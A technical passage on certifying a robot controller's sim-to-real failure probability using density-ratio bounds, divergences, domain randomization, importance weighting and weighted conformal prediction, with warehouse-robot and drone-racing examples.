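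Noise that has the same distribution in simulation and deployment contributes a factor of 1 to the ratio, however often the simulator redraws it. If engineers can show that failure depends only on some summary of the disturbances, such as the total push over a run, they need to compare only the distributions of that summary. This can reduce the ratio bound and never makes it larger than the bound for the full sequence, a property van Erven and Harremoës call data processing.

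### A limit from information theory

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, gives a lower limit on c. From the simulator to the site, it is the average of the log density ratio over deployment conditions:

KL(Q‖P) = ∫ q(x) log w(x) dx ≤ log c

The inequality holds because the divergence is the average log ratio, which cannot exceed the maximum, log c. For a uniform box inside a larger uniform box, the two sides are equal because the log ratio is constant on the site. For the centered normal site with a fifth of the sampling spread, the divergence is 6.78, which implies that c is at least 877, while its true value is 15,625.

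The divergence alone can show that a transfer will fail, because log c is at least as large as the divergence. The robot's deployment bound is vacuous once log c exceeds log(1/ε), which is 9.58. At the site that is one standard deviation off in every parameter, the divergence is 9.78, so the bound is vacuous there.

When the required violation probability is very low, a small divergence is a poor substitute for a small c. Heinlein and colleagues compared several distances on a family of 25 normal distributions, requiring a violation probability of at most 1% under each distribution. For each distance, they chose the sampling distribution closest to the whole family. The density ratio was at most 2.05, which allowed a violation probability of 0.49% under the sampling distribution. The corresponding rule for the Kullback–Leibler divergence required a violation probability of zero under the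 sampling distribution.

The divergence also explains why a small c becomes less plausible as the number of parameters grows. Statisticians face this problem in causal inference when they compare treated people with similar untreated people. They usually assume overlap, meaning that people with any given characteristics could be in either group. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that recording more characteristics makes this assumption less plausible, because treatment becomes easier to predict.

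In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) study a strict form of overlap that bounds the density ratio between the groups from above and below. They write the divergence between the groups as a sum with one term per characteristic, measuring how much that characteristic adds to the ability to tell the groups apart. No term is negative and the bound on the ratio caps the sum, so the average term must shrink toward zero as the number of characteristics grows.

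The same argument applies to a simulator and a site, and requires only the upper limit c. With c = 64 and sixty parameters, the average term is at most 0.069. If the parameters are independent and uniform, the site's values therefore cover about 93% of a typical parameter's range in the simulator.

D'Amour and colleagues also bound the distance between the two distributions' means. If the ratio has only an upper limit, c, this distance is at most √(c − 1) times the sampling distribution's largest standard deviation in any direction. For a uniform cube and c = 4, the average shift per parameter is at most 20% of the range with six parameters and 6.5% with sixty.

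This restriction is weaker if a few common factors account for most of the variation in both distributions. The means can then differ substantially even when there are many parameters. For this to apply, the simulator has to reproduce the common factors, which it cannot do if it randomizes every parameter independently.

### A single fixed environment

If the robot's parameters never change, Q puts all its probability on one point. Suppose first that the true environment is one of M candidate simulators and that the sampling distribution gives each candidate probability 1/M. The true candidate has probability 1 under Q, so c = M regardless of which candidate it is.

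If every run of a candidate has the same outcome, Q(F) is 0 or 1, so a deployment bound below 1 proves that the robot is safe. The 100,000 clean draws are enough for up to about 14,500 candidates, although running each candidate once would be simpler. If runs also include random noise, with the same distribution in simulation and reality, Q(F) can be between 0 and 1. For 100 candidates, the bound on the failure probability in the true environment is 0.0069.

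When parameters vary continuously, a single deployment condition has probability zero under P, so c is infinite. That condition could be in the failure set, however small the set is. Ruling this out requires an assumption about how behavior changes between neighboring conditions.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) presents a theory of domain randomization that contains the same factor M. The theory assumes that the real environment is among the simulators and that training finds the policy with the highest average reward over all of them. It then bounds how much less reward this policy earns in the real environment than the best policy for that environment.

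Chen and colleagues bound the loss in the real environment by averaging over simulators. Suppose some policy loses at most C in each of M simulators. The trained policy has the lowest average loss, so its average is also at most C and its total is at most MC. Since no loss is negative, its loss in any one simulator, including the one that matches the real environment, is at most MC. For a continuous range of simulators, they divide C by the probability of drawing a simulator close to the real one and add a term for the difference between neighboring simulators. If "close" means within a cube whose sides are a tenth of each parameter's range, this probability is one in a million for six parameters.

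The rest of their proof constructs a policy with a small C. This policy remembers earlier steps, so it can work out which environment it is in. If the simulators are clearly distinguishable, the loss grows only as a power of log H, where H is the run length. In general it grows at most like √H, up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no policy can avoid growth of this order in the worst case. Since the total reward can grow like H, the loss per step tends to zero in long runs.

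These results concern reward, and a policy that loses little reward can still be unsafe. In *One Net to Rule Them All*, Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025) trained a general neural network to race drones of two sizes, along with specialized networks for each size. Their reward counts progress along the course and subtracts 10 for a collision. In 1,000 simulated runs on the 3-inch drone, the general network averaged a higher reward than a specialized network (64.7 versus 60.0), even though it crashed in 5.4% of runs and the specialized network never crashed.

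*Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) reduces the factor M with data from the real system. The method fits a normal distribution over the simulator's parameters to recorded data and trains on conditions drawn from it. Given enough informative data, the fitted distribution concentrates around the true parameters. If it gives the true candidate a probability of at least α, the averaging argument yields a factor of 1/α instead of M, which is 2 when α = 1/2.

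Fickinger and colleagues also improve Chen and colleagues' bound for distinguishable simulators, replacing the cube of a logarithm with the logarithm itself. Both bounds concern lost reward. Fickinger and colleagues' convergence theorem gives no sample size at which α reaches 1/2, so an engineer cannot use it to calculate c from a particular set of recordings.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that trains a controller with a pessimistic form of domain randomization and guarantees safe transfer. But an engineer who already has a finished controller still has to bound its failure probability.

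### A worked example from drone racing

Ferede and colleagues publish both their randomization ranges and the measured parameters of their two drones, which is enough to calculate c for a real drone if we assume how much drones of the same size vary. That assumption is needed because they measured only one drone of each size. Suppose the parameters of a fleet of 5-inch drones vary independently and uniformly within 5% of the measured values. The table covers the nine parameters that the simulator draws independently, each from its own range.

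| Parameter | Simulator range | Assumed fleet range | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum propeller speed (rad/s) | 0–500 | 227–250 | 21.0 |
| Maximum propeller speed (rad/s) | 3,000–5,000 | 3,131–3,460 | 6.1 |
| Shape of motor response | 0–1 | 0.903–0.998 | 10.5 |
| Motor time constant (s) | 0.01–0.1 | 0.038–0.042 | 22.5 |
| Thrust coefficient | 10–30 | 25.7–28.5 | 7.4 |
| Drag, forward | 0.1–0.3 | 0.152–0.168 | 12.5 |
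| Drag, sideways | 0.1–0.3 | 0.228–0.252 | 8.3 |
| Yaw from propeller speed | 20–80 | 33.4–37.0 | 17.0 |
| Yaw from propeller acceleration | 2–8 | 6.17–6.81 | 9.2 |

The product is about 3.65 billion, so establishing a deployment bound of 0.001 would take roughly 25 trillion runs without a violation. Ferede and colleagues learned far more by simulating 1,000 runs at the measured 5-inch parameters, where the general network crashed in 1.2% of runs.

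A wider fleet would have a smaller ratio, but the fleet can't be widened much before it extends beyond the range the simulator samples. Doubling every width would divide the product by 512, to about 7.1 million. The fleet would then include drones with a maximum propeller speed below 3,000 rad/s, which the simulator never samples, so the true c would be infinite.

The simulator also has eight coefficients for the effect of the four motors on roll and pitch, and the four on each axis are correlated. For each axis, it draws a common level between 200 and 800 and then shifts each motor's coefficient by at most 50, so two coefficients on the same axis can differ by at most 100. The 5-inch drone's pitch coefficients already differ by up to 92, so varying each one independently by 5% would put part of the fleet outside the simulator's distribution and make c infinite.

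The measured 3-inch drone is already outside the set of conditions the simulator can draw. Ferede and colleagues chose the ranges to include both drones, and each of this drone's values falls within its range. But two of its roll coefficients, 479 and 650, are 171 apart, and the simulator can never draw that combination, even though both are well within the range from 200 to 800. No violation bound from the simulator therefore transfers to the 3-inch drone through c, yet the general network flew the real one around the course in all three of its test flights.

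## Handling conditions outside the sampled range and ratios known only from data

Suppose the slippery warehouse has a cold store, where ice makes friction lower than any value in the simulator, and 1% of the robot's runs take place there. Then no finite ratio bound c exists. The other 99% of runs have the same conditions as before, and a small change to the basic inequality gives a bound for them.

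### Leftover mass

Choose any number γ ≥ 0 and split the deployment density at each condition into the part up to γ times the sampling density and the excess above it:

Q(F) = ∫_F min(q, γp) dx + ∫_F max(q − γp, 0) dx

≤ γP(F) + E

The first integrand is at most γp, so the first integral is at most γP(F). The second integral is at most E, the same integral over all conditions, which measures the deployment probability in excess of γ times the sampling density. Conditions outside the sampled range contribute all their deployment probability to E because p is zero there. Tabri's formula for the exact transfer curve minimizes the same expression over γ, so the best γ gives the exact curve even when c is infinite.

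E is also called the hockey-stick divergence because the graph of max(w − γ, 0) is flat up to γ and then rises in a straight line. It is a standard tool in differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can affect the output of a program that processes sensitive data. Pure differential privacy requires that adding or removing a record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a fixed factor. Approximate differential privacy lets the probability exceed that limit by a small amount, and *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) identifies the smallest such amount that suffices for a given factor with the hockey-stick divergence. This amount is zero under pure privacy, and *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) uses that property to look for violations. In the robot's case, c is the smallest γ for which E is zero.

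In the warehouse with the cold store, the density on the slippery, heavy quarter of the cube is 0.99 × 4 = 3.96. With γ = 3.96, the leftover mass is the 1% of runs on ice, and the deployment bound is 3.96 × 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 ≈ 0.0103. Ten times as many clean runs would reduce the bound only to 0.01003, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.01. The robot might fail on every icy floor, and the tests would not show this because the simulator never samples icy floors. An operator who accepts one failure in 10,000 has to extend the friction range and test again, or keep the robot out of the cold store.

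### Choosing the threshold

As γ increases, the first term of the bound grows at rate ε, while E shrinks at a rate equal to the sampling probability of the conditions whose ratio exceeds γ. The bound is smallest at the γ where this probability falls to ε.

Suppose another 1% of runs happens in a loading bay, where each parameter stays within a tenth of its range. The bay fills a millionth of the cube and lies inside the slippery, heavy quarter, so its density ratio is about 10,000. The remaining 98% are spread evenly over the quarter with a density of 3.92. With γ = 3.92, both the bay and the cold store count as leftover, and the bound is 0.0203. Raising γ to 10,000 to cover the bay would increase the bound to 0.70. The smaller γ is better because the bay's sampling probability, 10⁻⁶, is well below ε. After ten million clean runs, ε would be 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the larger γ would be better, with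 a bound of 0.017 instead of 0.020.

The same method works for the two normal distributions whose means differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, where c is infinite. At the robot's ε, the best γ is 1.46, which leaves only 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ of the deployment probability uncovered. The bound equals the exact value, 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

### A robot policy outside its calibrated range

In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) measured how a safety cutoff performs outside the range of conditions used to set it. They studied simulated robot arms controlled by neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The system adds random noise to the network's action to produce several candidates and selects the best one. A separate predictor then estimates the risk that this action would exceed a force limit, and the system declines to act if the risk is above the cutoff. They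 set the cutoff using noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20, aiming for at most 5% of executed actions to exceed the force limit.

| Noise level | Median violation rate among executed actions |
|---|---|
| 0.20 (top of the calibrated range) | 4.4% |
| 0.21 | 5.4% |
| 0.22 | 6.3% |
| 0.25 | 8.7% |
| 0.30 | 11.2% |

When the experiment was repeated on many random splits of the data, the violation rate stayed below 5% on 86% of the splits within the calibrated range, but on only 34% at a noise level of 0.25. The system also became less cautious at that level, executing 84% of its decisions compared with 78% within the range. The median violation rate stayed between 3.8% and 4.4% in three other tests, which changed the objects, the set of tasks or a temperature setting.

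If the noise level is part of the operating condition, a level of 0.21 has zero probability in calibration. A deployment that always uses this level has a leftover mass of 1, so its deployment bound is vacuous. The measured violation rate was only slightly above the limit, because this system's behavior changes gradually with noise. The leftover mass doesn't reflect this gradual change, because it counts every condition outside the range as a possible failure.

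Violations were already more common near the edge of the range. The median violation rate was 4.4% at the highest calibrated level, compared with 2.7% over the whole range. Singh and colleagues recommend calibrating on a slightly wider range than the system will meet, for example up to 0.20 for a deployment that goes up to 0.15.

### Other distances at small probabilities

Many standard measures of the difference between two distributions, such as total variation distance (the leftover mass at γ = 1), stay finite when c is infinite. In the original slippery warehouse, without the cold store, this distance is 0.75. Adding it to ε gives a bound of about 0.75, while the density ratio gives a bound of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴.

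The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1 under the sampling distribution:

χ² = ∫ (w − 1)² p dx = ∫ w² p dx − 1

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns it into a bound on Q(F). Let 1_F be the function that equals 1 on the failure set and 0 elsewhere. Then

Q(F) = ∫ 1_F w p dx

≤ √(∫ 1_F p dx) × √(∫ w² p dx) = √(P(F)(1 + χ²))

When the site and simulator distributions are both uniform and the site's range lies inside the simulator's, w equals c on a set of sampling probability 1/c and zero elsewhere. Then ∫ w² p dx = c, and the chi-squared bound is √(cε). For the site that fills a third of each of the robot's six ranges, c = 3⁶ = 729. The chi-squared bound there is 0.22, while cε is 0.05.

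Because of the square root, halving the bound takes four times as many simulation runs. Reaching 0.001 at this site would take about 5 billion clean runs, compared with 5 million using the density ratio.

The chi-squared divergence is more useful when c is infinite only because of the far tails. For the two normal distributions a tenth of a standard deviation apart, χ² is 0.01 and the bound is 0.0084, which is valid but about 80 times the exact value. χ² is also infinite for the warehouse with the cold store.

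The same pattern appears in Heinlein and colleagues' comparison on 25 normal distributions, with a limit of 1% under each. The table's last column gives the violation probability allowed under the sampling distribution at each distance.

| Distance | Largest distance to the family | Permitted violation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | 2.05 | 0.0049 |
| Chi-squared | 0.36 | 0.0003 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.19 | 0 |
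| Hellinger | 0.23 | 0 |
| Total variation | 0.24 | 0 |

The chi-squared entry follows from a slightly sharper use of Cauchy–Schwarz, with 1_F − P(F) and w − 1 in place of 1_F and w:

Q(F) ≤ P(F) + √(χ² P(F)(1 − P(F)))

With χ² = 0.36, the right-hand side reaches 0.01 when P(F) is about 0.00026.

The value for total variation is zero because a distribution at distance 0.24 can put 24% of its probability where the sampling distribution has none. A failure set with P(F) = 0 could therefore still break the 1% limit. The Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the densities, has the same weakness.

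The Kullback–Leibler divergence becomes infinite in that case, but it increases very slowly as P(F) approaches zero. If Q(F) = δ, data processing gives

KL(Q‖P) ≥ δ log(δ/P(F)) + (1 − δ) log((1 − δ)/(1 − P(F)))

P(F) appears in the first term only inside a logarithm, which is multiplied by the small number δ. With a divergence of 0.19, Q(F) can therefore reach 0.01 even if P(F) is only 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is effectively zero.

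The density ratio does best in this comparison for every target below about 0.4. The other distances permit a larger violation probability for very lenient targets, but safety requirements are rarely that lenient.

### Small distances with a large gap in the tails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a small distance between two distributions can completely hide a difference in rare events. The paper forecasts an AI model's worst failures in deployment from a smaller evaluation in which every input receives a risk score. One of its propositions covers the case where evaluation and deployment inputs follow different distributions.

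In their construction, the evaluation scores follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The deployment scores follow the same distribution, except that a fraction 2/n of them come from a copy shifted upward by log n + D. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is then at most (3/n) log(1 + 2e^D). The Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, is at most 2(log n + D)/n. Both bounds go to zero as n grows, but the score that one in n deployment inputs exceeds is still at least D higher than the score that one in n evaluation inputs exceeds.

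For n = 1 million and D = 5, the divergence is at most 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and the Wasserstein distance is at most 3.8 × 10⁻⁵, but scores above 18.8 are about 298 times as common in deployment. The density ratio is also 298 throughout that region, so if failures are the scores above 18.8, multiplying by c gives the exact failure probability.

Schwarzer and Niekum also give a bound that does transfer, assuming that deployment scores exceed each high threshold at most ρ times as often as evaluation scores do. Under this assumption, the score that one deployment input in n exceeds is no higher than the score that one evaluation input in ρn exceeds. The assumption is weaker than a ratio bound on all conditions because it compares only the probabilities of high scores.

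### Guarantees from Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Wasserstein distances

Vincent and colleagues compare the costs of runs rather than the operating conditions. Their measure is the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest amount by which the probability of staying below some cost is higher in simulation than in reality. If each run either succeeds or fails, a distance of at most α means that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α. The robot's deployment bound is then ε + α.

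This guarantee doesn't require densities, and α can cover errors in the simulator's physics as well as a change in conditions. Vincent and colleagues tested it on a simulated four-legged robot by changing the noise in its starting state. The bounds held at the stated confidence level whenever the increase in failure probability was within α.

The user has to supply α, which Vincent and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult. For the mobile robot, α would have to be about 2 × 10⁻⁴ to match the bound of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the original slippery warehouse. Establishing such an α from real runs would require bounding the real failure probability almost as tightly, which would take tens of thousands of runs.

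The Wasserstein distance gives a guarantee for costs that change gradually with the conditions. If a change of one unit in the conditions changes the cost by at most L, and the Wasserstein distance between simulation and deployment is at most ρ, then

average cost in deployment ≤ average cost in simulation + Lρ

*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (Herceg and Antunes, 2026) builds this penalty into the design of linear controllers. The penalty stays finite for conditions outside the sampled range. Since L depends on the controller, the design method can also favor controllers that are less sensitive to disturbances.

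The numerical example is a simple moving mass controlled over ten steps, with ρ = 0.08 and the average disturbance shifted by an amount within that distance. A bound without the penalty was too low at every training-set size tested, while the bound with the penalty held. The controller designed with the penalty also had a lower average cost after the shift.

Failure jumps from 0 to 1, so no finite L applies to it directly. An engineer can get around this by replacing failure with a cost based on the robot's smallest clearance from any object during a run. The cost is 1 at zero clearance and falls linearly to 0 at a clearance of s. If clearance changes by at most L per unit change in the conditions, the Wasserstein inequality gives

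Q(F) ≤ P(clearance below s) + Lρ/s

The test must then count near misses as failures. The bound still works poorly for sites with a narrow range of conditions, because turning a broad distribution into a narrow one moves a lot of probability. In the slippery warehouse, the mean friction and the mean payload each differ from the simulator's by a quarter of the range, so ρ is at least 0.35. With s = 0.2 m and L = 1 m per range, Lρ/s is at least 1.8 and the bound is vacuous. The Wasserstein guarantee suits small displacements better, such as a slightly miscalibrated sensor.

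### Estimating the ratio from site logs

So far, the deployment density has been known, but an engineer may have only a log of conditions at the site. The simplest approach is to divide the cube into cells, count the log entries in each cell and calculate a Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its deployment probability. Dividing this limit by the cell's known sampling probability gives an upper limit on its average density ratio.

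Suppose the log from the original slippery warehouse contains 10,000 independent conditions. Splitting each parameter's range in half gives 64 cells, and the 16 in the slippery, heavy quarter contain about 625 entries each. If the engineer divides an error probability of 0.001 equally among the cells, the upper limit on the average ratio in a cell with 625 entries is about 4.7, compared with a true value of 4. The deployment bound would then be 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, with a total error probability of 0.002 because the simulation test adds another 0.001.

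However, the limit applies to the average ratio in each cell, and the ratio can be far higher in a small part of the cell. Cell averages are therefore sufficient only for failure sets made of whole cells. If 1% of deployment runs took place in the loading bay, the average ratio in the surrounding cell would be 4.6, with an upper limit of about 5.3, and the engineer would promise a failure probability of at most 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. But a robot that failed everywhere in the bay would fail in 1% of its runs, and the simulation could easily miss this because only one draw in a million lands there.

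Averaging over smaller cells hides less of the variation in the ratio, but each cell contains fewer entries. Ten intervals per parameter would give a million cells, and the upper limit on the average ratio would be about 2,070 even for an empty cell. The deployment bound would therefore be at least 0.14, although the true c in the original warehouse is 4.

Measurement error can hide peaks as well. For instance, a noisy slope sensor spreads the entries for perfectly level floors over a small interval, which makes an infinite ratio look finite. Consecutive entries may also describe nearly the same conditions, so 10,000 entries may contain much less information than the calculation assumes.

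An assumption about smoothness can limit the ratio's peaks. If the ratio never exceeds twice its average in any cell, the warehouse's limit of 4.7 becomes 9.4 and the deployment bound is 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) consider cases such as a car trained on images from day and night but driven only at night. Their basic method takes the density ratios and their upper bound as given. To estimate both from data with a guarantee, they assume that the distributions are smooth.

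Truncating an estimated ratio does not replace this assumption. Cai, Jiang and Li (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization*, require the estimated ratio to be bounded and note that truncation can always achieve this. But their main guarantee also assumes that the estimate is perfect. If the true ratio exceeds the cutoff γ, truncation removes exactly the leftover mass E, which the engineer must still add to the deployment bound.

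### What a finite log cannot confirm

Without an assumption such as smoothness, no finite log can confirm a ratio bound that holds everywhere. If a millionth of any deployment distribution's probability is moved into a region with sampling probability 10⁻¹², the ratio there becomes at least a million, but a log of 10,000 deployment conditions has only a 1% chance of containing one from that region. Making the region smaller raises the ratio without limit and does not make the region easier to detect.

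Moving this probability changes Q(F) by at most a millionth, so it matters little to a bound that includes leftover mass. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, found the same contrast when they studied whether an outsider can verify a program's privacy by running it repeatedly. If the tester knows nothing about the output distributions, no number of runs can verify pure privacy, which limits the ratio everywhere, but a finite number can verify approximate privacy, which allows some leftover mass. The number of runs their method needs grows in proportion to the number of possible outputs and the inverse square of the permitted error.

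Gilbert and McMillan also consider a tester who receives a possibly false description of the output distributions. The tester can then verify pure privacy if every output has positive probability, but the number of runs needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest output. An engineer who uses a histogram is in a similar position, because the engineer knows the sampling probability of every cell and needs a longer log for smaller cells.

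Privacy auditing methods usually search for violations, so they produce lower bounds on the leftover mass. *Auditing Differential Privacy Guarantees Using Density Estimation* (2024) draws samples from two output distributions, sorts them into equal bins and compares the histograms. *DP-Auditorium* (2023), a library of auditing tools, relates the hockey-stick divergence to the classification problem of telling the two sets of samples apart. A classifier that succeeds has found a region where one distribution exceeds γ times the other. The engineer needs an upper bound on E, which a failed search does not provide because such a region may still exist.

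That upper bound cannot be very small if it comes from a log alone. Even if none of 10,000 entries lies outside the sampled range, the bound is 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ at a confidence of 0.999, which is more than twice the original warehouse's deployment bound of 2.8 × 10⁻⁴.

If the log records all six parameters, the engineer can run the simulator on the logged conditions. Each entry is a draw from Q, so 10,000 clean runs bound Q(F) directly by 6.9 × 10⁻⁴, and no density ratio is needed. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee a smaller value at the same confidence. A failure region with that deployment probability and a negligible sampling probability would have a 0.001 chance of appearing in neither the log nor the original simulation. Estimating c is worthwhile when the engineer knows something the log cannot show, such as a physical limit on floor friction or on how sharply conditions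 can cluster.

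## Getting a tighter bound from the samples already drawn

The deployment bound cε uses only the number of runs and the number of failures. The simulation log also records the six parameters of every run, so the engineer can see which of the 100,000 runs had conditions like those at the site.

### Counting the draws inside the site's range

Suppose site conditions are uniform on a box inside the simulator's cube, and the engineer fixed this box before looking at the results. The uniform draws that land in the box are then independent draws from the site distribution Q, so the zero-failure formula applies to them, with their number n in place of N.

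| Share of each range | Typical number of draws inside | Bound from those draws | cε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1,562 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |
| A third | 137 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| A fifth | 6 | 0.68 | vacuous (1.08) |

The last two columns nearly agree because n is close to N/c, so a broad test of N runs provides about as much evidence as N/c runs on site. Counting the draws that land inside keeps the bound below 1 as long as there is at least one, but six clean runs are weak evidence, no matter how many others took place elsewhere.

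Counting helps more when the controller fails under conditions that never occur at the site. If ten of the 100,000 runs had failed, all outside the box, ε would be 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. For the site that fills half of each range, cε would be 0.015, while the count would still give a bound of 0.0044.

The engineer has to fix the box in advance because a box drawn afterwards could leave out the failures. Each site also needs its own share of β. For twenty sites of this size, the count gives a bound of 0.0063 at each, while cε stays at 0.0044.

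If the samples were used to build the controller, the count requires fresh draws. A scenario design meets the requirement in every draw by construction, so finding no violations inside the box does not test it. If the design is convex, the scenario theorem can give a bound without fresh draws. The draws outside the box are treated as fixed constraints, and the theorem is applied to those inside. With ten decision variables and 1,562 draws inside the box, the bound is 0.014. A trained network always requires fresh draws.

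### Rejection sampling

When w varies across conditions, the engineer can still extract a sample from Q by discarding some of the runs at random. This is rejection sampling, a technique that John von Neumann published in 1951:

1. Compute the density ratio w(x) for each draw x.
2. Pick a random number u between 0 and 1, without regard to the result of the run.
3. Keep the run if u ≤ w(x)/c, and discard it otherwise.
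4. Count the failures among the kept runs and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound.

The density of kept draws at x is p(x)w(x)/c = q(x)/c. The kept runs are therefore independent draws from Q, and on average there are N/c of them. For a uniform site, w/c is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, so the method reduces to counting. Park and colleagues use the same method to turn a calibration set from one distribution into a smaller one from another.

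In the earlier example, where the distributions are centered normals and the spread at the site is a fifth of the sampling spread, c is 15,625, so rejection sampling keeps about six of the 100,000 runs. Because the selection is random, two engineers with the same log would keep different runs. One might keep three and get a bound of 0.90, while the other might keep eleven and get 0.47. Repeating the selection until the bound looks good would invalidate the bound.

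### Importance weighting

In this example, rejection sampling discards a run with a ratio of 5,000 about two times in three. Importance weighting instead keeps every run and counts each failure in proportion to its ratio:

estimate of Q(F) = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ), summed over the runs that failed

The estimate is correct on average, because the average of w over draws from P that fall in F is the integral of q over F. Its variance is

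(1/N) × [ ∫_F w² p dx − Q(F)² ]

If failures are rare and occur equally often at high and low ratios, this is close to Q(F)(1 + χ²)/N, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. A test with n draws from the site has a variance of about Q(F)/n. The weighted runs are therefore worth about

n_eff = N/(1 + χ²)

site tests, a number known as the effective sample size. The usual way to estimate it from a log is (Σ wᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ². In the example with normal distributions, 1 + χ² is 2,075 and n_eff is 48, compared with the six runs that rejection sampling keeps. For a uniform site, 1 + χ² equals c, so weighting gains nothing.

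Suppose an early version of the controller fails in a tenth of site conditions, regardless of their ratio. The weighted estimate of its failure rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for an estimate from six runs.

The effective sample size does not depend on where the failures are, and *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) warns that ignoring the quantity being estimated can cause a substantial error. If all the failures have ratios close to c, the integral in the variance is close to cQ(F), and the weighted runs give only about as much precision as N/c site tests. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) works through the approximations behind the effective sample size formula.

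This matters most after a clean test, meaning one with no failures. The weighted estimate and its estimated variance are then both zero, but they don't give a valid upper bound on Q(F). A bound must allow for every failure set that the draws could easily have missed, and the worst of these lies where the ratio peaks. For the normal example, the exact transfer curve gives a bound of 0.30, the same as about 20 clean site tests would give. With 48, the bound would be 0.13.

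More clean runs make the effective sample size even more misleading. After ten million clean runs, n_eff would be about 4,800, and 4,800 clean tests at the site would give a bound of 0.0014. The exact curve gives 0.0081, which is much closer to the basic bound of 0.011.

### How many draws importance weighting needs

The variance may overstate the number of draws needed, because a few rare, very large weights can dominate it. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that the required number is roughly the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the simulator to the site, if log w varies little across site conditions. In the normal example this is 877, compared with 2,075 from the variance. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that the divergence-based number never exceeds the variance-based one and that the gap between them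 can be arbitrarily large.

These numbers apply to averages of ordinary size. For a small failure probability, an error of 0.001 may be larger than the quantity itself, so Chatterjee and Diaconis ask for a small relative error. The required number is then roughly

exp(average of log w over failures in deployment) / Q(F)

If Q(F) is 0.001 and failures are unrelated to the ratio, the expression equals 877,000 in the normal example, almost nine times the number of runs available. If w is constant on the failure set, the expression equals 1/P(F), about the number of draws needed to see one failure. Weighting makes better use of the failures in the log but does not make up for failures that were never sampled.

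The threshold is only a rough guide. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) points out that the full theorem also depends on how much the log ratio varies over the failures. According to *Beyond exponential tilting*, part of the error bound shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of draws, so halving that part takes sixteen times as many draws.

The effective sample size computed from a log can also be far too high. Suppose 1% of the slippery warehouse's runs are in the loading bay, which fills a millionth of the cube. There is a 90% chance that none of the 100,000 draws lands there. If none does, the weights in the log are all zero or about 4, and the usual formula gives an effective sample size of about 25,000. The true value of N/(1 + χ²) is about 960, because the ratio in the bay is about 10,000.

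Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the variance estimated from a log has the same weakness. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total, averaged over repeated batches, and give 1% as an example of an acceptable share. In the normal example the share is about 7%, so 100,000 draws are too few by this standard. Their check fails too in a case they construct where, as in the loading bay, nearly all the extra weight is on one condition that the draws usually miss. An engineer who knows both densities can avoid the problem by calculating χ² directly.

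### Weighted conformal prediction

A measurement such as stopping distance contains more information than whether the robot hit something. Suppose the engineer wants a safety zone around the robot long enough for it to stop in at least 95% of runs on site. Conformal prediction sets such limits from recorded data without assuming a particular shape for the distribution. If the data were recorded on site, the limit would be roughly the 95th percentile of the stopping distances.

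*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extends the method to recorded runs from another distribution. The extended method weights each recorded distance in proportion to its density ratio. It also gives the new run a weight, placed at an infinite distance in case that run is worse than every recorded one. The limit is the 95th percentile of this weighted distribution. If the ratios are correct up to a common factor, the new run stays within the limit with probability at least 95%.

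Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 NASA measurements of airfoil noise, aiming for intervals that contain 90% of new values. After a shift in the conditions, ordinary intervals contained 82.2%, and weighting raised this to 90.8%. The weighted intervals' coverage varied more from one data split to another than coverage did without a shift. Ordinary intervals computed from a subsample of the effective size varied almost exactly as much, so the effective sample size explained the extra variation.

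Their guarantee averages over all the batches the engineer might have drawn, but the engineer has only one. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (Pournaderi and Xiang, 2024) derives bounds for the batch actually drawn. Those bounds grow with the largest ratio and contain an unknown constant, so nobody can use them to certify a particular limit.

*Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) removes the constant. If the limit is too low, the recorded distances below a certain fixed value must carry too much weight. This can happen only if a single sum of independent terms is large, and a standard inequality bounds the probability of that. The engineer then uses a slightly higher percentile, chosen to keep that probability below β. Without this correction, the limit is too low for about half of all batches.

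### A largest ratio of 21

The size of Pournaderi's correction depends mainly on the chi-squared divergence and on an average of the largest ratios. For a tolerance of 5%, the average covers the 5% of deployment conditions where the ratio is highest.

In Pournaderi's main example, a small group makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and about 1% of deployment. The ratio of deployment to calibration probability is 21 in this group and 0.99 everywhere else. A method that scales by the largest ratio treats the sample as 21 times smaller, and rejection sampling keeps only about 5% of it. But even if every prediction for the group were wrong, those errors would use only about a fifth of the 5% tolerance. The average of the highest ratios is 5.2 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.2, so most of the data remain useful.

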